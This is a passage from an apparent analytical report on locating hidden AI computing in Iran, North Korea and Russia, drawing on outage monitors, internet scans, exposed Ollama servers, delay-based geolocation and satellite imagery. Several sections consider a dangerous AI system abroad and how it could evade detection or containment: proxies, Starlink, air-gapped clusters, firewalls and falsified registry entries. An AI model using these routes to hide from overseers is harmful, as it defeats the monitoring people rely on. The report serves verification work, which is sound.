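Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the start of the shutdown to March 1, a day later than the others. They used data from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. Censys keeps unresponsive machines on its list for up to 72 hours, so a shutdown can show up late in its data. Traffic records are more reliable for dating the start, and they show it on February 28.

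### Who stayed connected

IPinfo, which pings addresses around the world every week, has published the most detailed list of the Iranian networks that stayed connected. They presumably stayed connected because the state protects them. *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured* (Heywood and Martins, 2026) reports that the number of Iranian networks that replied to at least some pings fell from 488 to 47 in January. In the second shutdown it fell from 489 to 72 in early March, then rose to 218 by mid-April.

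Iran Telecommunication Company, the largest provider, had 0.3% of its usual number of responsive addresses in mid-April. The state gateway company had 116%, Shiraz University 135%, Shahrood University of Technology 125% and the cloud provider Arvan 103%. Heywood and Martins point out that this pattern matches a government scheme that gives selected businesses, academics and officials access to the global internet. The list would be an obvious place to start for someone looking for protected computers.

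But some of these networks may not have been protected. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka checked the routes to the networks that stayed visible and found that only about 2% of the paths to ArvanCloud crossed an Iranian gateway. The rest led to servers abroad that share its addresses. The gateway could not cut these servers off, so their survival is not evidence of the state's priorities. Nearly a quarter of the roughly 7,150 persistent machines in the networks they list were in networks that outsiders reached without passing through Iran.

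It is harder to tell whether the universities were online. After each shutdown, Censys counted about 3.3 million Iranian machines, 3.6 times as many as before January. About 89% of them gave an empty reply on a single port. The two researchers queried every address in 20 of the affected /24 blocks and received identical 46-byte replies from most of them, including addresses ending in .0 and .255 that no machine could have been using, so equipment at Iran's gateway was evidently generating the replies. These false replies made several universities seem to come back online in mid-March, but the University of Tehran and Sharif University had no visible machines on at least 12 of the 14 days studied in late March and early April.

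This does not refute IPinfo's results, because IPinfo used a different protocol (ping) and named other universities. Still, a network that the state had left connected should stay near 100%, so a rise to 135% during a blackout needs an explanation. IPinfo could check its results by pinging addresses that cannot belong to a machine. On January 9, at least, some universities were online for a few hours, when both Cloudflare and Kentik recorded traffic from them.

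The survivors behind the gateway are mostly infrastructure. They include 2,484 persistent machines at the mobile operator MCCI, 418 at Iran Telecommunication Company and 186 at the gateway company itself. HostIran, a hosting company, had 1,228 and is probably the most interesting entry for anyone looking for computing capacity, though the data do not show who its customers are or why it stayed up.

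Kentik put Iran's remaining traffic in March at less than 1% of normal, with further drops on March 2, 5 and 15. The March 15 drop reportedly coincided with a crackdown on people sharing approved connections. On February 28, a little-known provider called Negintel saw its share of Iran's requests to Cloudflare rise from under 1% to 35% or more at times, which suggests that someone had exempted it or had not yet blocked it.

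Outside observers can't see some approved users as separate networks. From January 13, traffic to the state gateway company's own addresses rose and fell with the time of day, though little of Iran's traffic normally ends there. Madory thinks this traffic was probably passing through proxies for approved users. If so, foreign logs would show the gateway's address instead of the user's.

The list of addresses still online also became less useful as the government approved more people, because an active address could now just as well be a shop owner's phone as a ministry's server. Madory's *Iran’s Internet Blackout* (2026) found that traffic in the spring was orders of magnitude higher than during the January shutdown, and growing. Officials and allies of the government had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, and mobile operators had begun to sell "Internet Pro" to businesses. IODA's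 *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports a slight rise in telescope traffic from IranCell, one of the operators in the scheme. Active probing was still at about 3%.

### A network that switched itself off every night

Starting on January 11, Pars Oil & Gas, a state-owned company, withdrew its routes every day at about 17:00 local time and announced them again at about 08:00 the next morning. It stayed offline from February 28 to March 8. Madory does not give a reason. The company may have wanted to reduce its exposure to attacks when nobody was at work.

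IODA's graph shows the pattern clearly, but its alert rule would soon stop triggering. The network is offline for 15 hours out of 24, so after the first day the median of the previous 24 hours is zero, and no count can fall below 99% of zero. Cheek and colleagues warn of this problem with outages that recur daily. An operator who connected a machine for only a few hours a day could avoid alerts this way without intending to.

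The company's computers presumably kept running at night. A withdrawn route shows only that the operator closed the connection, and this operator did so on a schedule.

A sudden outage can sometimes help locate a network's equipment. The state broadcaster's routes disappeared at 17:00 UTC on March 1 and came back 17 hours later. Airstrikes had targeted the broadcaster, but Madory does not link the outage to a particular strike. A strike on a known building at that minute would have been fairly good evidence that the network's routers, or their power supply, were there.

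### North Korea and Russia

North Korea's public network has only four /24 blocks, so losing any one leaves 75%, which is low enough to trigger IODA alerts from both BGP and active probing. Outages are therefore easy to detect, but their causes are difficult to determine.

In June 2025 North Korea lost its internet connection for several hours. The cybersecurity researcher Junade Ali noted that the routes through China and Russia had both failed, and thought the cause was internal. His reasoning is sound, because the faulty authorization of March 2025 had shown that the two links served different prefixes, so a fault at one foreign carrier should have left part of the network reachable. But it doesn't show which internal cause was responsible, since both links meet at Star, where a broken router, a power cut or an order from above would have the same effect. A flood of hostile traffic could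 also overwhelm Star, but flow records would probably show it, as they did in October 2026.

Russia's shutdowns have mostly affected mobile internet in individual regions. Since the spring of 2025 the authorities have imposed them repeatedly, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones, while fixed lines have generally kept working. In 2025 the authorities also began to let phones reach a list of approved Russian services during the cuts.

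IODA is poorly suited to detecting mobile shutdowns because phones typically do not answer pings (APNIC, *IODA*, 2024). Its automatic alerts therefore missed the shutdown of mobile networks that Pakistan ordered for its February 2024 election. Usage data from Google and Cloudflare work better because they come from what people do on their phones.

For mapping, these cuts are much less informative than Iran's. Data centers use fixed lines, so a mobile shutdown does not show which ones are protected. The approved list is a little more helpful, since an observer can look up each service's addresses and see which networks host it. But the list covers services the public needs, such as banks, taxis and government portals, and there is no reason to expect an AI cluster on it.

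### Use in a search for AI systems

Outage monitors could help most with an AI system that is already active abroad. If a series of attacks appears to come from Iran and continues in March 2026, the attacker needs one of the few connections that still work, which shortens the list of suspect networks from about 490 to perhaps 72. If the attacks had instead stopped at 07:06 UTC on February 28, this would suggest that something they depended on was behind the gateway.

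Both inferences can be wrong. The attacker could use a smuggled Starlink terminal, whose traffic does not pass through the Iranian gateway, or could have moved the system to a rented server in another country before the shutdown. An attack can also stop for unrelated reasons, and there are many of these in the first hours of a war.

Traffic volume is a poor guide to the size of an AI system. Language models produce text in tokens, which average about four bytes each in English. A cluster generating a million tokens per second would send out about 32 megabits per second, plus overhead. A good home connection can carry that much, and it would not stand out in national traffic totals even if all of it crossed the border.

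Most importantly, monitors cannot show that a disconnected cluster has stopped. A model can run without the internet as long as it has electricity and its stored files. It could keep serving users over Iran's domestic network, or train on data its operators had already downloaded, while every outside signal read zero. The server that researchers rented in 2025 was unreachable for seven days, and they could not have known from their failed pings whether it was switched on.

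If a country's links were cut to contain a dangerous system, outage monitors could confirm within minutes that most traffic had stopped and could identify some of the remaining connections. They could not confirm that the system was off, and the shutdown would also remove the scans and traffic records that might have helped to find it.

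## Internet-wide scans and placing an address on the map

Outage monitors record whether an address replies. Internet-wide scans also record what the reply contains, which often identifies the software on a machine and sometimes the machine's owner.

### How a scan works

Censys runs one of the largest scanners, and two researchers used its data to study Iran's shutdowns. The paper *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scanner works in two phases.

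First, the scanner sends a SYN, the short packet that opens an ordinary connection, to one port on one address. If a program is listening on that port, the machine replies that it is ready to connect. Censys sends about 26.5 million probes per second, so each public address receives one about every two and a half minutes, usually on a different port each time.

A reply at this stage is weak evidence of a running service, because some firewalls and gateways accept connections on every port. In the second phase, the scanner connects again and tries to identify the protocol. Mail servers and some others send a greeting, called a banner, as soon as someone connects. If no banner arrives, the scanner tries the protocol normally used on that port, then other common ones, for example by requesting a web page. Even an error message can identify the protocol, since a mail server answers a web request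 with an error in the mail protocol's format.

Many programs also offer an encrypted connection. They start it by presenting a certificate, a signed file that lists the domain names the server may use. A certificate can link an otherwise anonymous address to a company, and addresses that present the same certificate probably have the same operator.

Finally, Censys compares the responses with about 10,000 fingerprints, which are rules that match a response to a product. One rule matches a web page titled "WAC6552D-S", the model number of a wireless access point.

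### Coverage and errors

Shodan, which launched in 2009, is an older search engine of the same kind. Durumeric and colleagues, who work for Censys, compared Censys with Shodan and three other engines. They were evaluating their own company's product, but they describe their tests in enough detail for a competitor to repeat them.

A scan to estimate Censys's coverage tested a random 0.1% of all combinations of address and port and found 4.1 million services. Censys already listed 98% of those on the ten most popular ports, but only 62% of those across all 65,535. It tries about 200 ports on every address daily, while a full pass over all ports takes nine months. The lower coverage of unusual ports matters because most services use them. For example, less than 3% of web services are on port 80, the standard one.

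To estimate accuracy, the team looked up 10,000 random addresses in each search engine and tried to connect to the services it listed. About 92% of the entries in Censys were correct, compared with 68% in Shodan and 10% in the Chinese engine ZoomEye. Most of the errors were old entries for services that had since gone offline, but others were false positives. For example, Shodan listed 216,000 systems running CODESYS, a program for controlling industrial equipment, when it had found only about 2,600. Its rule accepted any reply on port 2455 that contained the words "operating" and "system".

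The random scan used as the benchmark also came from outside, so both it and Censys missed any service that does not respond to foreign probes. The 98% is therefore a share of the services that outsiders can reach, which is an important limit when studying closed states.

How many machines a scan can reach depends partly on where it is run from. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues scanned from seven networks and found that a scan from a single network missed, on average, 1.6% to 8.4% of web servers and 8.3% to 18.2% of machines that accept SSH, a protocol for remote login. Censys reduces these losses by scanning from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong. Using several locations helps with temporary faults and with blocks on particular networks, but not when a country blocks all foreign access. Durumeric and colleagues note that Russia began to block some foreign access after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.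 Scans from these three cities therefore probably undercount Russian machines.

Scanners can also miss servers that are online only briefly. Durumeric and colleagues set up 100 honeypots, decoy servers that record who contacts them, on Google's cloud. The median time to discovery was 5.7 hours for Censys and 60.9 hours for Shodan, so a server rented for an afternoon may be offline before either records it.

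### Scans of North Korea

North Korea's network is small enough for one person to scan in full. In *Your Friendly North Korean Network Observer*, nknetobserver describes scans that began on December 19, 2011, two days after Kim Jong Un became leader. By September 2014 the researcher had completed three scans of all 65,535 ports on each of the 1,024 addresses, and several partial scans.

The number of visible machines hardly grew in that time. Most were web, mail and name servers running Linux. In 2014 some web servers began to report Red Star, North Korea's own version of Linux, around the time that machines running Red Hat, an American version, disappeared. One Cisco router accepted remote logins from anywhere. A few machines were probably not supposed to be there, including a MacBook Air recorded in March 2012 with remote control of its screen enabled. It might have belonged to a visiting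 journalist.

For *North Korea Scans*, R4yGM repeated the exercise in 2021 from rented servers in the United States, Britain, Singapore, Germany and the Netherlands to see whether North Korea blocks particular countries. Most of these scans covered fewer than 10,000 ports, because tests had found few open ports above that number.

As of April 2026, 17 of the addresses that IPinfo places in North Korea answered a ping, according to its *North Korea*. Even if all 17 belong to Star Joint Venture, they make up only 1.7% of its addresses. The number in use is higher, because some web servers ignore pings and some addresses carry only outgoing traffic. In 2017, the security company Trend Micro found that foreign visitors to North Korea shared a small group of addresses, and saw web traffic from 13 of them. A scan might find nothing at any of these addresses even while dozens of people were using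 them.

### The server that someone left open

Outsiders have learned more from two configuration errors than from most of these scans. In 2016 a misconfigured North Korean name server allowed the security researcher Matthew Bryant to copy its complete list of .kp domains. The list had 28 websites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Here's what North Korea's websites look like*. Researchers already knew about most of them, but the list also showed how many they had left to find, which they could not learn by scanning for websites one by one.

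The second error let anyone view the files on a cloud storage server at a North Korean address without a password. Nick Roy, who writes the North Korean Internet blog, discovered the server in late 2023. 38 North's *What We Learned Inside a North Korean Internet Server* (2024) describes what he and 38 North saw there during January 2024. New files appeared every day, containing instructions for animators and the results of that day's work. Many of the instructions were in Chinese, with Korean translations.

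The files included material for season 3 of the Amazon series *Invincible*, for a series due to air on HBO Max, and for a Japanese anime. 38 North found no evidence that the companies knew North Koreans were involved, and thought the work had probably passed through several subcontractors. It thought the work was probably done at the April 26 Animation Studio in Pyongyang, which the United States sanctioned in 2016, although no document named the studio.

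38 North also examined the server's access logs with researchers from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Several logins came through virtual private networks (VPNs), services that forward traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere. Others came from one address in Spain and three in China. Registries list two of the Chinese addresses in Liaoning, a province that borders North Korea and where many of its overseas IT workers live. DistrictCon's *Inside a Misconfigured North Korean Server* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, adds that the server held video tours of factories and evidence of overseas shopping.

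A routine scan of this server would have recorded an address, an open port and the name of a storage program. That might have been enough to show that a machine existed, but identifying its users and their work required the files and logs. An open folder of training logs would be far more useful than any number of banners to someone looking for an AI system. But nobody can plan on a folder being left open by mistake, and this server appeared to be out of use by the time 38 North published its report.

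The server's purpose also explains why scans of North Korea find so little. Most IT workers there have no direct internet access. An organisation typically has one or two connected computers, which staff may use only with permission and under supervision, so it needs a relay server to move files in and out. The animators' computers were somewhere behind the server, where no scanner could reach them. 38 North expects that other organisations have their own relays for work such as software development.

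### Exposed AI model servers

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, is among the easiest AI software to find. It normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but its standard installation with Docker, a tool for packaging software, opens port 11434 to the network, and many tutorials tell users to open it too. Ollama doesn't ask for a password, so anyone who sends a request for "/api/tags" to that port receives a list of the installed models.

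Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned port 11434 on every IPv4 address daily for a year. They found 10,473 servers on February 14, 2025 and 16,059 on February 13, 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, but more than a quarter appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five days.

Published totals vary widely, mostly because counting methods differ. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, counted 175,108 machines over 293 days, many of them online only briefly. insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found more than 25,000 in Shodan, 22 times as many as researchers at Cisco had found with the same query seven months earlier. Better indexing probably explains most of the increase, because Xu and colleagues were already finding more than 10,000 servers a day in 2025, though insecurestack suspects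 it explains only part.

Honeypots, or decoy servers, also inflate the totals. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) began with 21,100 hosts and removed those offering more than 45 services, which is typical of honeypots, leaving about 10,600. More than a quarter of these used a port other than 11434, so the daily scans by Xu and colleagues would have missed them.

The most recent count for Russia is from LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), which found 12,269 exposed servers worldwide in February 2026. Of these, 393 (3.2%) were in Russia, which ranked seventh. The Mainstream's *Study uncovers massive global exposure of unsecured Ollama AI servers* (2026) reports that Russia also ranked seventh in the SentinelLABS study.

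LeakIX published figures for only ten countries, not including Iran. Canada was tenth with 256, so Iran had at most 256. A count in March, during the second shutdown, would have missed nearly all of Iran's servers. The false replies from Iran's gateway should not have affected LeakIX's figures, because they were empty and so contained no list of models.

Other programs do the same job as Ollama. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,012 endpoints, or points of access, for a wider range of model-serving software. Some domain names recurred very often, which the paper describes as a possible sign of automated hosting templates, so there were probably fewer separate deployments than endpoints.

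### What an exposed server reveals about its hardware

Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* points out that Ollama does not report what hardware it runs on. The size of the models on a machine hints at how much memory it has. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up at least 35 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits, the most common format in the SentinelLABS data, and the machine needs that much memory to run it well. But Ollama can run models on an ordinary processor, though more slowly, so a large model does not prove that the machine has any AI chips.

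In the Censys study, 87% of running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, small enough for a good gaming computer to handle. Only 0.07% took up more than 500 gigabytes. Running a model of that size entirely on H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, would take at least seven of them.

insecurestack tried to infer the chips from number formats. In a sample of 254 European servers, it found 17 with models in a format called MXFP4 and 13 in FP8, and concluded that these machines must have Nvidia's Blackwell or H100-class chips. This goes too far, at least for MXFP4. Blackwell chips process the format directly, but other hardware can convert it. OpenAI distributes its gpt-oss models in MXFP4, and people run the smaller one on home computers. The list also shows which models someone has downloaded, even if they never ran. A different request shows which models are in memory, and only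 8% to 12% of the sampled servers had one loaded.

The speed at which a server produces text would be better evidence of its hardware, but measuring it means using a stranger's computer without permission. Xu and colleagues only read lists and version numbers. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 servers it had found that looked open, and only about 1,500 returned any text.

These counts are also a poor sample of a country's AI hardware, because they include only machines that someone left open to the internet. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data was smollm2:135m, a 271-megabyte file small enough to fit on a phone. An organisation with a thousand AI chips would probably put them behind a firewall, and a single rule blocking outside access to port 11434 keeps a server off all these lists.

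Someone other than the owner may also be using an exposed server. Nearly half of the machines in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. An attacker could run part of a harmful agent on an open server in Moscow without the owner noticing, and the address in a victim's log would then lead investigators to the server's owner, who is also a victim. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of the machines it studied, depending on the method.

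### Registry entries and location databases

The simplest way to locate an IP address is to look up the registry entry for its block, which gives a country code and often a postal address, though the block's holder supplies much of this information. Companies such as IPinfo and MaxMind combine registry entries with other evidence and sell databases that assign each IP address to a country and usually a city.

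Trend Micro compared these sources with the actual locations of several blocks that had some connection to North Korea in 2017:

| Addresses | Country in registry | Country in location databases | Actual location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 210.52.109.0/24 | China | China | China |
| 5.62.56.160/30 | North Korea | North Korea | Czech Republic |
| 5.62.61.64/30 | North Korea | Mongolia | Czech Republic |
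| 172.97.82.128/25 | North Korea | North Korea | United States |
| 185.56.163.144/28 | North Korea | North Korea | Luxembourg |
| 88.151.117.0/24 | North Korea | Russia | Russia |

North Korea borrowed the first block from China Unicom. The four blocks in the Czech Republic, the United States and Luxembourg belonged to VPN companies that advertised a connection through North Korea. Trend Micro suspects that the companies entered North Korea's country code in the registry and that the databases copied it. This may have been a marketing stunt, but an attacker could use the same trick to make a server in Prague look North Korean to someone reading the log.

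IPinfo lists 2,312 addresses under North Korea, but Star, the only network it lists there, has 1,024. The other 1,288 must belong to networks based elsewhere. IPinfo's example of an address in Pyongyang, 104.28.197.243, is in a Cloudflare block. Cloudflare forwards traffic for users of its privacy services and labels some of its addresses with the user's country, which might explain the entry.

### Measuring distance by delay

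Delay provides a check that does not depend on anyone's paperwork. Light in a glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. A ping has to go there and back, so only half of the round-trip time counts towards the distance:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms / 2) = 100 × round-trip time in ms

A machine that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the probe that contacted it. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds delay. With probes in several cities, an analyst can draw a circle around each one, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap.

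Response times are much better for ruling out locations than for confirming them. IPinfo's listing includes a North Korean address that took 82.34 milliseconds to answer a probe in Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East. That puts the address within 8,234 kilometres of the probe, a circle that contains Pyongyang, about 1,300 kilometres away, but also Moscow and Berlin. An operator can make any machine seem farther away by delaying its replies. Making it seem closer is much harder because it cannot reply before the probe arrives.

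Even an excellent round-trip time measurement does not show which building an address is in. A time of one millisecond from a probe in central Moscow only places the address within 100 kilometres of the probe, an area that contains the whole city and all its data centers.

### The North Korean address near Guangzhou

In the same April 2026 listing, the address 175.45.178.141 answered a probe in Guangzhou, in southern China, in 7.45 milliseconds. The address belongs to Star, and IPinfo counts it as North Korean. But a reply that fast can come from at most 745 kilometres away, and Pyongyang is about 2,100 kilometres from Guangzhou, so the machine that answered was not in North Korea.

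This conclusion depends on the probe being in Guangzhou. If IPinfo had rented the server from a seller who misstated its location, and it was in northeastern China, the reply could have come from Pyongyang. That seems unlikely, because IPinfo has also recorded a Star address that answered a probe in Hong Kong, about 130 kilometres from Guangzhou, in 6.39 milliseconds.

The most likely explanation is that Star has equipment in or near Hong Kong, where its upstream provider, Cenbong, has its registered address. A network often puts a router where it connects to its provider and gives it an address from its own block. The 2014 scans weakly support this explanation because nknetobserver found a Cisco router at 175.45.178.129, only twelve addresses away, and operators often number their network equipment from one small range. But Star could have rearranged its addresses since then.

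A device along the way, such as a firewall or a filter against hostile traffic, may also be answering pings meant for machines farther on. Iran's gateway produced false replies in a similar way. Or a Chinese network might be using the address internally for something else, in which case the ping never left that network.

Probes in other cities could help decide between these explanations. If the delays from Seoul, Tokyo and Singapore all pointed to a machine near Hong Kong, the probes were presumably reaching the same equipment. If the probes in each city received a reply within a few milliseconds, separate devices must have been answering. Neither result would locate the computers in North Korea that use the connection.

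### Machines that scans cannot reach

A firewall can drop every packet from unapproved addresses. A scanner then receives no reply, and the machine looks the same as an unused address. Operators, including many with nothing to hide, routinely do this for security.

When many machines share one public address through a gateway, an arrangement called address translation, a scanner reaches only the gateway. Sharing also makes an address in a log weak evidence of who was responsible for the activity. Between August and December 2016, Trend Micro saw 175.45.178.102, one of the addresses that visitors to North Korea shared, sending emails designed to install ransomware. It was one of about 80,000 addresses in the campaign. Criminals abroad had most likely infected a computer behind it, so the emails were probably not a North Korean operation even though they came from North Korea.

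A proxy, which forwards traffic between a user and a server, defeats delay measurements as well. A ping to a proxy in Frankfurt measures the distance to Frankfurt, even if the AI chips are in Siberia. An investigator could compare the ping with the service's response time, which includes the trip from the proxy to the real server. For a web page, an unexplained 80 milliseconds might reveal a second machine far away, but the time a language model takes to compute its answer would usually hide the difference.

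Operators can also use hardware in another country. 38 North mentions North Korean workers who paid someone in the United States $400 a month to host four laptops, which they controlled remotely so that their traffic had ordinary American addresses. A rented cloud server serves the same purpose. With either method, the scan and the delay both give the right location for the hardware, but neither reveals who controls it.

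An air-gapped cluster has no connection to any outside network, so it has no public address to probe. Its operators can carry a model's files in on a disk and take the results out the same way. They still need a building, electricity and cooling.

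## Finding a data center in satellite images

A satellite can photograph the building that houses an air-gapped cluster, even though no network scanner can reach the machines inside. Whether an analyst recognises the building depends partly on image detail, but mostly on having a reason to look there.

### Ten metres and thirty centimetres

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like photographs taken from above. The most useful free images come from Sentinel-2, a group of satellites in the European Union's Copernicus programme that pass over each place about every five days. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. Commercial images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor can have pixels 30 centimetres wide.

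Sentinel-2 images can show that someone has cleared a field or put up a large building, and roughly when, but an analyst needs a commercial image to tell a cooling tower from a generator. At Google's data center in Omaha, for example, one building's seven cooling towers have fans 5.5 metres across, according to Epoch AI. Each fan is about half as wide as a Sentinel-2 pixel, so it can't be seen in those images, but it is about 18 pixels wide in a 30-centimetre image. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that recognising a data center's main features requires a resolution of at least 50 centimetres, and the small fans on some cooling units are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres.

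Sharp images are also much less frequent. On September 3, 2026, Epoch AI's entry for the Omaha site had five high-resolution images, the latest from May 13. Customers can order a new image, but clouds may spoil it, and FAS notes that older images are easier to get than recent ones.

Price is another limit. Satellite images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS. At $15, one set of images covering the whole country would cost about $1.8 million for North Korea, $25 million for Iran and more than $250 million for Russia. A government could easily afford the North Korean set, but few research groups could, and the cheapest images are unlikely to be the sharpest.

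### What distinguishes a data center from a factory

None of Epoch AI's three features (external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation) is enough on its own to identify a data center, since hospitals have generators and many factories have substations. The main building is usually large and flat-roofed, so it can look like a warehouse, but trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest an actual warehouse.

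Cooling equipment comes in two common forms. Cooling towers stand in clusters and have a few large, round fan openings on top. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes in rows, with many small fans. Some data centers, including those built to Amazon's standard design, have no obvious fans outside. An Amazon building of this type can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

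Backup generators look like pale shipping containers, evenly spaced along the walls of the main building. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, but they may have exhaust stacks. The largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load, so a short row of generators does not always mean a small site.

Substations vary the most between countries. In the United States they are usually open grey lots with steel frames, transformers and cables. Chinese operators often put them inside a plain rectangular building, so that only the cables are visible. FAS also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is a reason to enclose them. Many areas of Iran have a similar climate, so the lack of an open substation does not rule out a site there.

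FAS drew most of its descriptions from American sites and warns that fans and chillers can look different in other countries. An analyst searching Russia or Iran would benefit from first studying images of known data centers there.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic than Epoch AI about visual features. They think satellites are unlikely to separate AI data centers from ordinary ones and may struggle to separate either from other industrial buildings, though cooling could help. They and Epoch AI probably disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Epoch AI usually has a report that a company is building a data center in a certain area, so it needs to pick out the right building. An inspector who finds an unexplained building in a closed state has to consider everything else it could be.

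### From a first clue to a confirmed site

Epoch AI's researchers learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times and read that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county by hand, found a large area of freshly cleared land and zoomed in on the buildings. The buildings matched an Amazon data center that Epoch AI had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed that the site was Amazon's.

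Most searches start from a public clue. If it gives only a city or county, the researchers search the area in Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images. If that fails, they use AI tools to search for documents, such as building permits, that contain a more precise address.

Once analysts have a data center's location, they buy a sharp satellite image of it or order a new one. They can then estimate the site's power by identifying and counting the cooling equipment. Earlier images, including those from Sentinel-2, show when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished construction.

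The researchers also look for permits, which can provide information that the images don't. An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and how much power each can supply. The application may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, which images can't show before construction starts.

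Sometimes the researchers find a data center they were not looking for. They were searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, because they already knew Meta's Prometheus was there, and they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

This approach has worked well. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its directory covered 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 2026, the estimate had risen to 46%. Its confidence interval is wide, partly because the world's total capacity is hard to estimate. Epoch AI bases that total on its chip sales data.

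The 46% is a share of computing capacity, so a few huge sites count for more than hundreds of small ones. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The missing capacity therefore includes data centers it never tried to find, and the 46% doesn't measure how often a search succeeds. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, and the two foreign ones named in its overview are both in Malaysia.

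Nobody has measured what the coverage would be without local documents. A second team could test this by trying to reconstruct the directory from only satellite images and the foreign press. It would probably find most of the largest American sites, which attract reporters and take up a lot of land. It would do worse on sites below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says are often missed even now, and it would learn less about owners and future plans.

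Even this test would overstate how well the procedure works in a closed state, because American companies announce many of their projects and local newspapers report on them. Russia's commercial data center operators also advertise, so the procedure might still work on their sites, but in North Korea it would often fail at the first step.

### Recognising a site and searching a country

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

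Cooling equipment could explain the difference. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square metres but produces enough heat to need an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A lot of cooling equipment beside a small building is therefore unusual. Smaller data centers, however, can use the same kind of equipment as hotels and supermarkets.

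The evidence for a sharp boundary at 10 megawatts is thin. A classifier that recognises half of all small data centers would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The perfect score for large sites is also less impressive if there were few of them. A classifier that recognises 90% of large data centers would get 20 out of 20 right about 12% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the boundary rests on a single analysis. In their view, it shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not how small a data center a better method could detect.

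They do not report how often the classifier mistook another building for a data center. This false positive rate matters at least as much as the number of data centers recognised when searching a whole country. Nearly every image in a national search shows something other than a data center, unlike the images chosen for a test, so even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 500,000 buildings worth checking. Twenty of them are data centers above 10 megawatts, and the classifier recognises all twenty. The number of false alarms is then the false positive rate multiplied by the other 499,980 buildings:

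| Illustrative false positive rate | False alarms | Data centers among the flagged buildings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 5,000 | 20 of 5,020 (0.4%) |
| 0.1% | about 500 | 20 of 520 (3.8%) |
| 0.01% | about 50 | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary buildings, but just one flagged building in 251 is a data center. The search is still useful because it cuts the list from 500,000 buildings to about 5,000. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would finish in roughly five months of full-time work.

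Some buildings are still hard to identify after this review, such as factories with their own chillers, generators and substations. Studying the image for longer may not settle what they are. An investigator would need other evidence, such as purchase records, a company's website or a photograph from the ground.

The classifier also needs sharp images of all 500,000 buildings. Searchers could save money by first using Sentinel-2 to find large, recently constructed buildings, then buying close-up images of only those. But they would miss a cluster installed in an old factory. FAS considers automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual at present", and thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Clymer's result is consistent with this view, because recognising a data center in a selected image is only one part of a search.

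### Ajman and Memphis

FAS tested what satellite images add when a data center's location is already known. Its first case was a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced in October 2024. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and said construction had begun.

A Sentinel-2 image from October 14, the day before the announcement, supports that statement. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line where workers had disturbed the ground. A sharper image taken a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

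On April 21, 2025, Khazna next announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations. The metal supports were still nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", though the eastern end of the building still had bare foundations at that point.

Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the first phase would be complete in December 2026. An analyst with no access to the company could have seen from the images that the first date was unrealistic.

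Construction images can also show details that the roof later hides. FAS suggests that the foundation layout could indicate how many rows of racks the operator plans to install. This would be valuable in a closed state, but only if someone photographed the site while the foundations were visible. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards near a housing development, with little to suggest that a data center was coming.

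The second case was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which was already operating. FAS identified cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, backup generators, gas turbines and three substations. It based its power estimate on a marked-up satellite image published by the local utility, which gave the capacity of one of the larger substations as 150 megawatts. Another substation was about the same size, so FAS inferred that it could supply a similar amount, and a later statement from the utility supported this.

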